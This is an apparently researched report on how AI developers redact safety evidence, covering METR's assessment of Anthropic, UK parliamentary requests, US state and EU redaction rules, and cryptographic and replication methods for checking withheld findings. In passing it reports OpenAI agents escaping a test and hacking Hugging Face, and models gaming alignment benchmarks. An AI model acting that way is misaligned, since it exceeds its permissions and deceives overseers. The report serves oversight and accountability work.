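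Even in the franker statement, "a majority" could mean three items out of five or nineteen out of twenty, and the most informative evidence may not be the most alarming. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. An outsider who saw everything might therefore have reached a different conclusion without either side having made a mistake.

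### What readers can check

METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss publicly. The evidence it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

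Such a table tells readers where the gaps are, so they can judge each conclusion separately:

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | An analysis of benchmark scores, with its ranges | Intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the increase | Some comments and informal polls from staff | Part of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations |
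| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | METR's general reasoning | Details of the bottlenecks and forecasts |

The first conclusion has the most public support. METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but only for well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and easily graded results. Most of the team thought the pace had about doubled, but METR would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

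The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. With other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate could range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

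METR's overall estimate of about 2 is close to the 1.9 from the benchmarks, so the redacted evidence can't have moved the central figure far from what readers can see. It may have made METR more confident in that figure, or persuaded it to discount the 1.4. By contrast, readers can do little to check the claim about bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, treats the absence of obvious bottlenecks as an important result, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

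Anthropic did let METR publish some valuable information, including the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at the released models could argue that there was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much less plausible.

Other evidence survived redaction even though it was weak. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and how fast individuals work is different from how fast a company improves its models. The measures METR found more useful are missing, so a reader who judged the evidence by how striking it looked would give the polls far too much weight.

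News reports leave out more detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3, both of which are public.

### The public and private "factor of 2"

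METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private wording. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

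METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was consistent with this but would have been equally consistent with 1.2, so a reader could not have known which was closer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would have been no longer and would have revealed no training method.

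The August and November figures use different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public claim compared its research with what it could have done without AI. METR compared the current pace with an earlier period. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without that contribution, the pace would be 1.2, so the extra help from AI makes the work about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). The pace can therefore have doubled even if AI's recent contribution is less than a factor of 2. Including the help that AI already gave in the earlier period would raise the 1.7 figure.

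The wording mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when a risk needs more attention. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" would have had less reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

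### Anthropic's reasons and the case for open evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

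This reason combines a confidentiality redaction with something like a hazard redaction. A method that speeds up AI research is a trade secret, and spreading it could also do harm if faster AI development is dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", so the company can consistently present its rivals' acceleration as a danger. It also profits from staying ahead of them, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

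The argument is also stronger for some items than for others. A description of a new training technique could clearly help a competitor. It is less clear how much a competitor would gain from a rounded estimate of overall algorithmic progress, though even a single number might show which kinds of research are working. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

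Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. If Anthropic would otherwise have refused access, a heavily redacted assessment is better than none. But if it would have accepted somewhat stricter limits on redaction, the public lost evidence for no good reason. Only Anthropic knows what it would have done, and a company has little incentive to reveal how much more it would have conceded.

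Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a more general objection in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to test it. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment benchmarks, which test whether they behave as intended, only because training taught them to game such tests. Cotra thinks nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment.

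If Cotra is right, a trusted evaluator can't fully replace publication. A bank examiner with access to confidential accounts can apply rules that other people have already debated, but someone estimating the pace of AI research also has to choose the method. METR's own range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much that choice matters. Publication would let more readers propose other methods and find errors that a small team missed.

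The main reply is that the evidence needed to develop the standards may also help competitors. Publishing older data could reduce this conflict, since a two-year-old training method is less useful to a rival but may still help test whether an evaluator's approach works. But older data would not help anyone judge the current risk.

### Whether METR is independent enough

The more readers have to rely on METR's judgment, the more its independence matters. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. As evidence of the ties, Gyges cites METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social connections to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. By comparison,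 the law would generally bar an accountant from auditing a company whose staff the accountant had lived with or dated.

Gyges published this in September, before the main redactions, but later events are relevant to it. METR disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

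However, METR has published several criticisms of Anthropic, including its verdict in May that the evidence in a risk report was inadequate. It also has other sources of money, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But even a financially independent evaluator can't assess an unreleased model if the company won't cooperate.

An evaluator's close ties to a company weaken its reassuring findings more than its alarming ones. Suppose an impartial evaluator would call a risk low 90 percent of the time when it is low and 20 percent of the time when it is high. A "low" verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of low risk, and a reader who thought low risk 50 percent likely should now think it 82 percent likely. If a friendlier evaluator would say "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 50 percent when it is high,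 the ratio falls to 1.9, and the reader should move only to 66 percent. But a "high" verdict from the friendlier evaluator has a ratio of 10 in favour of high risk, compared with 8 for the impartial one.

It isn't obvious which kind of finding the November assessment is. Rapid acceleration alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may also impress customers. Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so they can't have been very unwelcome.

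### Requests from Parliament

Two committees of the UK House of Commons have asked for information that companies had not published or that the government might hold. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask what companies must report after such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

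Onwurah planned to publish the letter and the reply. But the questions went to a minister, not OpenAI, so the answers could contain only what the government had learned. Outside investigators would need evidence from the companies. METR had published proposals in July on what access they might need and how they should share their findings. Agreeing on publication terms before an investigation starts would be sensible, because afterwards the company knows which findings it would like to remove.

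On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, asked Anthropic for the complete version of METR's November assessment by 4 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Anthropic could instead justify each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, gave one reason for all the redactions: the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

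Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a second letter under the same title. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public version, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's stated reason is a much better argument against publishing the document than against giving the committee a confidential copy. Competitors would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked, and Anthropic had already trusted METR with the same information. The company could reasonably ask how the committee would store the document and who would read it. The committee would also need specialist help, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers had struggled to interpret much of the evidence.

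## What the law allows developers to redact

The UK committee that wanted METR's full assessment had to ask Anthropic for it by letter. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on when a developer may redact its own safety documents, and a voluntary European Union code deals with similar issues.

The three state laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They do not cover most red-team findings about ordinary fraud or rude answers.

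### California's five grounds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets a developer make redactions that are necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law (*Business and Professions Code* section 22757.12). The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

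The law does not list embarrassment, a promise to a contractor, or the need to keep test questions out of later models' training data as grounds for redaction. A developer could probably call a private test a trade secret, though. Martinez points out in a law review comment that developers often use other firms' information under confidentiality agreements, and that the right to redact covers only published documents.

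A developer has to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows. This limit is sensible, because a notice naming a toxin that a model can help people make from kitchen ingredients would reveal the information the redaction was meant to hide. But the law sets no minimum level of detail. "Redacted for public safety" might be enough, although "we removed the success rate on 50 biology tasks" would be far more useful and almost as safe. None of the three states requires the developer to disclose whether a redaction is material.

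The five-year rule requires developers to keep the information they redact, but not the evidence behind it. It applies to a redacted success rate, for example, but not to the transcripts of the tests. An investigator could later confirm what the developer had written, but might not be able to check whether the testers had counted correctly.

A bigger gap is that developers may not need to redact at all. For each new model, a large developer must publish "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and it can do so in the system card. The law does not define a summary. A developer that leaves a number out of one has arguably not redacted it, and so does not have to explain the omission. OpenAI's two-sentence quotation from its pandemic experts might well qualify as a summary. The main safeguard is a separate ban on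 materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, contains no clause giving the state routine access to unredacted documents. The Office of Emergency Services does receive summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public can't obtain either through a records request. Few red-team findings would count as critical safety incidents. The definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not if it does so in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The other kinds of incident all involve actual harm.

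*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while government bodies verify it. The state has few ways to verify redacted documents. The attorney general could probably demand the redacted text during an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

### What New York dropped

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is almost word for word California's, with the same five grounds for redaction, the same duty to explain redactions and the same five-year retention period for the unredacted information.

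The original version of the RAISE Act was stricter. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have seen a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request, and the developer would have had to keep it for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The final text has neither provision. Suppose a developer publishes a redacted document with a new model in January 2027 and withdraws the model in January 2034. The original rule would have required it to keep the unredacted protocol until 2039, but the final one allows it to discard the removed text in 2032, five years after publication, while people are still using the model.

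New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, including further reporting or publication requirements. The office could use this power to require a standard redaction notice, or a count of the tests that a summary leaves out. For now, most of what the office receives will stay private. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that those reports are exempt from the public records law.

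### Illinois's audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, repeats the five grounds, the duty to explain and the five-year rule. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

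The auditor must have access to the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, and may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the redaction clause and the ban on misleading statements. An outside auditor will therefore be able to compare the published text with the original and report any material breach. But the auditor doesn't have to repeat the tests, so a developer could pass with an accurate account of a badly graded test.

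Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". The report itself has to cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with any material deviations and recommended improvements
- the developer's internal controls
- who carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest
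- the method and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signed certification

The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. But state officials receive the redacted copy, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms. The act gives them only a redacted version even if they request the report. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

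So the developer redacts the report that assesses its own redactions. The developer would still need a permitted ground for each cut, and no such ground seems to cover a sentence like "two redactions were unjustified".

### The European Union's two versions

Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which applies to the most advanced models, provides for two versions of a developer's safety report.

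The fuller version goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must provide it before they put a model on the market. This version includes the results of the relevant tests, how the developer ran and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, which the Office can use to check the grading. The developer may redact it only if national security law requires redaction.

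The public may get a summary, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not require it to mark or explain those removals. The developer must keep its documentation, including detailed descriptions of the tests and their results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

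The AI Office therefore sees much more than any of the three states, but European readers may learn less about what is missing than readers in California. The Office can't freely pass on what it knows, because Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Article 53(7), which the European Commission (2025) cites in the Code's transparency chapter, applies that duty to developers' documentation. Anyone can request a document under the EU's general rules on access, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or public security.

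By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, along with many smaller companies. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act but can show compliance in other ways. It also gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them.

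### The four regimes compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Same as California | Same as California | Public version: effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information. AI Office's version: national security law only |
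| Duty to explain | Character and justification, as far as the reason allows | Same as California | Same as California | None for the public summary |
| Retention | Five years | Five years | Five years; audit reports for deployment plus five years | At least ten years from market release |
| Regulator's access | No routine access to unredacted documents | No routine access, but the office can make new rules | Redacted audit report; the auditor sees unredacted documents | Nearly unredacted report, and more on request |
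| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01 percent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million. But the European fines are for breaking the AI Act, which does not itself require a public summary of safety tests. A developer that gave the AI Office misleading information would be much more likely to be fined than one that published a vague summary.

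### One missing percentage

Suppose testers remove a model's safeguards and give it 50 tasks from a biological weapons test, and the model provides usable help on 31 of them. The developer publishes a report with the result, 62 percent, blacked out.

In California, the developer could argue that the figure would attract people who want such help, or that it would show competitors how capable the model is. Both arguments are fairly weak. The figure reveals no method, and the developer could have disclosed even less by writing "more than half", so it is harder to claim that the whole result had to be removed. The developer might also argue that it didn't have to report the test. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, so help that anyone could find in a textbook doesn't count.

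Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. That protection doesn't cover red-teamers who aren't employees, although they may know the redacted number. A biologist who reads the report and finds the redaction suspicious can complain, but has no right under SB 53 to see the redacted text.

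The developer could avoid most of this by writing that the model "gave useful help on some tasks". The report would then contain no black bar and no explanation, and the biologist would have less reason to complain. The attorney general would have to show that "some" was materially misleading for 31 out of 50 tasks, and the developer could reply that it had chosen the word in good faith.

New York has the same rules on blacking out text, but a repeat offender could pay up to $3 million, and the new office could require developers to publish such figures. The RAISE Act does not itself protect employees who report violations, but Illinois's act does. Until audits begin, Illinois will treat blacked-out text much as California does. After that, an auditor could see the redacted 62 percent figure, judge whether the developer had a good reason to remove it, and report a violation if not. The auditor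 could also object to the phrase "some tasks" as misleading. New York and Illinois both rule out private lawsuits under these laws, so only the attorney general in each state could sue the developer.

Under the EU Code, the developer could not withhold the figure from the AI Office. It could leave the figure out of the public summary, without marking the omission, if it considered the figure commercially sensitive. The Office could challenge that decision, but the biologist probably wouldn't know that anything had been left out.

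### Enforcement by December 2026

No regulator appears to have publicly penalized a developer over a redaction under any of these rules by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. California's had been in force for eleven months, but its scope is narrow. Pho reported that the law did not apply even when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems (*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

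The footnotes to Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 contain roughly the kind of notices that the state laws require. Those laws probably don't cover the much larger redactions in METR's November assessment, because they apply only to what a developer publishes to comply with them, and METR published the assessment. Anthropic's contract with METR, not SB 53, determined what readers learned about those redactions.

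California may soon revise SB 53. On 7 December, legislators introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses in *RTFB* as bringing the law "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

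## How a withheld finding can be checked without being published

None of the laws on redaction lets the public see what a developer has removed. But a developer can give outsiders reasons to believe a secret result, either with cryptography or by showing it to people those outsiders trust. Which method helps depends on whether a reader suspects the developer of inventing the result, altering it later, picking it from a larger set, grading it badly or exaggerating its meaning.

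### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. To commit to a secret report, a developer hashes it together with a long random value and publishes the code. When the developer later releases the report and the random value, anyone can hash them again and check whether the result matches the published code.

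Suppose the testers of the invented chatbot, which leaked answers to 12 of 40 forbidden questions, commit to that count using a toy hash function. The function squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 9,973, so they hash 12 and publish 144. This doesn't hide the count, because a reader can try all 41 possible counts in a few minutes and find that only 12 gives 144.

The testers can hide the count better by writing a random three-digit number after it. If the count is 12 and the random number is 583, they hash 12,583 and publish the result, 541. A reader who tries all 41,000 combinations now finds eight that give 541, with counts of 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27, 32 and 37, and can't tell which is right. But the testers can also lie about the count. If 12 leaks become embarrassing, they can claim that the count was 2 and the random number was 610, because 2,610 also gives 541.

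Modern hash functions such as SHA3-512 close this loophole because nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same code. The testers can therefore open the commitment in only one way. They can also make the random value too long for anyone to try every possibility (128 bits allow more than 10^38).

Long documents need the random value too if most of the text is public. If a developer publishes a report with the name of one toxin blacked out, along with a hash of the full version made without the random value, a reader could try each known toxin in the gap until the result matched the published hash.

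A matching code proves that the developer had exactly this text when the code first appeared in public, but the text may still be false. A developer could also publish codes for two contradictory reports and later reveal only the more convenient one, so readers need a list of every code, including those for reports the developer never reveals.

Anthropic keeps such a list for the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview and its other models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the list held 7,349 SHA-3-512 codes, and the same dashboard had public advisories for 98 separate findings, about 1.3 percent of the list. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, its code stays on the list with a mark beside it, so anyone who compares the list with an earlier copy would notice if a code had been deleted.

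The dates on the list are less useful because they come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the code. For an outsider who needs to know when a text existed, the oldest independently saved copy of the list is more reliable.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose a waiter claims to tell two brands of cola apart by smell, but won't say how. A customer secretly flips a coin to decide which one to pour, then asks the waiter which it is. Someone guessing would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million. The customer already knew each answer, and so learns only that the waiter can tell the colas apart.

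A zero-knowledge proof applies this idea to a mathematical claim. The prover answers random challenges that only someone with the secret could answer reliably, and the answers reveal nothing about the secret except that the prover has it. In a published proof, a hash of what the prover has already committed to determines the challenges, so nobody has to be present to ask them and the prover can't pick easy ones.

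Google used such a proof in March 2026. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that a future quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits (the quantum version of bits) could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin in minutes. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times as large. The researchers withheld their quantum circuits, the exact sequences of operations, because an attacker could use them, but they worried that an unsupported estimate could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, write that Google consulted the US government, and they urge other teams to adopt the same approach.

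The proof works like this:

1. Google feeds a secret circuit into a public program that simulates it.
2. The program derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself.
3. It checks that the circuit gives the right answer to each one. The task is to add two points on an elliptic curve, a crucial step in the attack.
4. It counts the qubits and operations that the circuit uses.
5. Google publishes a proof that the program finished without an error and that the counts stayed within stated limits.

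A circuit that failed on 1 percent of inputs would have less than a 1 in 10^39 chance of passing all 9,024 tests. One that failed on 1 input in 10,000 would pass about 41 percent of the time, but the attack can tolerate rare failures. The proof covers only the addition step. Estimating the resources the whole attack needs, and then its running time in minutes, takes further calculations and assumptions about future hardware that readers have to accept.

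Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a better result. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes errors in the program that counted the operations. The firm gave some operations an invalid type number, so the program carried them out without counting them. It also used the same qubit as both input and output, which let it erase information in a way that no quantum circuit can. Its proof passed Google's checker with a count of zero Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive kind of operation, when the true number was nearly 6 million. The firm could have forged any figure, including one less likely than zero to make an expert suspicious.

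Google fixed the program, and the record for the second version of Babbush and colleagues' paper mentions the bug. Trail of Bits writes that Google's scientific claims are unaffected. The cryptography also worked, since the forged proof correctly showed that the program had accepted a secret input. But readers had to trust the program as well as the mathematics, and Trail of Bits found the errors only because Google had published the program. A developer that uses this method for a red-team finding should also publish the code that does the checking.

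### What a program can decide

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), zero-knowledge proofs provide assurance about "a precisely specified computation". Such a proof can show that a circuit passes certain tests, because a program can run the tests. It can't show that a text would help a novice make a poison, because that depends on what novices already know, what equipment they have and whether they would notice a mistake. Researchers have to study people to find that out.

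A developer could prove that a particular AI judge rated a secret reply as useful. Readers would then know what rating the judge gave, but not whether it was right. Souly and colleagues found graders that overrated empty replies, and proof that the graders gave those ratings would not have made the ratings correct.

Some parts of a finding can be proved without publishing it, though. The chatbot's developer could commit to all 400 transcripts and prove that the judge marked exactly 15 of them as successes, which would rule out a miscount. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) demonstrated such proofs for models' test results, but only on systems no larger than small transformers (the type of network behind chatbots). A dishonest developer could still have typed the transcripts by hand. To rule that out, the developer would also have to prove that the chatbot's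 model generated the replies.

### Proving which model replied

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype for this purpose that the company built with researchers at other institutions. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights (its parameters). With each reply, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that those weights produced the reply without revealing the weights.

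The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for every 16 million requests or so |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
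| Storing a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead | About 72 times the normal chip time across runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

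A 72-fold overhead is far too high for a company answering millions of customers, but a red team needs proofs only for its own transcripts. At the measured speed, one chip could prove 400 transcripts of 1,024 tokens each in about an hour, producing 7.5 GB of proofs. Computing time and storage are therefore not the main obstacle for a model of this size.

The proofs' limited coverage is a bigger problem. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, describes FlashProve's limits. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the model's most probable next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. The system doesn't check the random sampling that makes a chatbot's answers vary, and it has proved only windows of 1,024 tokens, which would be too short for many long conversations. If somebody cuts off the end of a reply, the rest still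 passes as a shorter reply. The bomb instructions in the Scots Gaelic paper, which broke off during the first step, could therefore have come with a valid proof.

FlashProve also checks a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds slightly differently. On two sets of text, the most likely next token differed between the two versions of Llama 6.8 and 9.4 percent of the time. Even at the lower rate, if each difference were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being identical in both. Testers would therefore have to attack the whole-number version and then show that it behaves enough like the real product for the result to matter.

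*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by spot-checking the ordinary version's calculations. At the default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make the proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song explicitly leaves small changes to the output outside the guarantee. That is reasonable for customers checking whether they got a cheaper model, but it makes the guarantee much less useful to someone reading a red-team transcript, where one altered word can turn a refusal into an agreement.

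Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token, the random sampling and the point where the reply stops. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public. Anyone with the right hardware and the prompts could rerun those models without Sable.

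Anyone who checks any of these proofs has to see the prompt and the reply, which are often the parts too dangerous to publish. A commitment to the weights also doesn't cover filters that run outside the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, so proof that a reply came from that model might not show which product a tester used.

These systems could be more immediately useful to evaluators, who could confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a FAR.AI event, this appears technically feasible with current methods. But as with Google's proof, the software could contain errors. Although the FlashProve team used a proof assistant to prove the protocol secure, Pogorelec reports that the proof does not guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code match.

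### Confidential replication

A developer can also let someone repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement. Six outside security firms do this for Anthropic, reproducing each reported software flaw before deciding whether it is real. A hash would not have exposed the few percent of findings they failed to confirm, because a mistaken report can be hashed too.

A government institute could do the same for the invented chatbot. It would need the same model version and safeguards, the exam disguise, the 400 transcripts and the grading rule. It would repeat some of the attempts and regrade some of the transcripts without seeing the original grades. It should read all 15 successes, since there are so few, and a random sample of the failures. If a tenth of the failures had the wrong grade, a sample of 30 would have about a 4 percent chance of including none of the errors.

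The institute could publish a statement such as "We repeated 100 tries and got 5 successes. We disagreed with 2 of the 45 grades we checked." Readers would learn that the attack is real, that the original rate of 3.75 percent is plausible and that the grading was mostly sound, without learning anything about the exam disguise.

A replication that uses the same grading rule can repeat its errors, so the institute should also grade some replies by its own standard. Without the complete logs, the institute can't tell from the 400 transcripts whether the developer ran another 2,000 tries and left them out. The agreement also has to let the institute announce a failed replication.

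### Supervised access and stand-in tasks

Supervised access lets vetted researchers work with the withheld material while the developer keeps control of it. They might read the transcripts in the company's office and leave without copies, much as foreign experts handed back their copies of the draft bird flu papers in 2012. They can ask questions the developer never thought of, which someone repeating a fixed test can't do.

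Researchers can also get supervised access to the model itself. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) announced Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic let selected partners use the model instead of releasing it to everyone. The project was meant to secure critical software, but the partners could also see for themselves whether the model was as good at finding flaws as Anthropic claimed. METR's staff inside Anthropic have broader access and more freedom to publish.

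The developer usually chooses which researchers get access, and may prefer people who are unlikely to cause trouble. It can also monitor what they look at. This kind of check would be more convincing if an outside body chose the researchers and the developer could object only for stated security reasons.

Harmless stand-in tasks let outsiders try at least part of the test. Google published its simulator with harmless example circuits, including one that adds 1 to a three-qubit number. Trail of Bits tried its method of hiding operations on a simple adding circuit of its own before scaling it up. The harmless circuits revealed faults in the checker but could not show whether Google's secret circuit worked. Similarly, outsiders could use a biology test on a harmless organism to check a developer's procedure and grading rule.

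### Escrow

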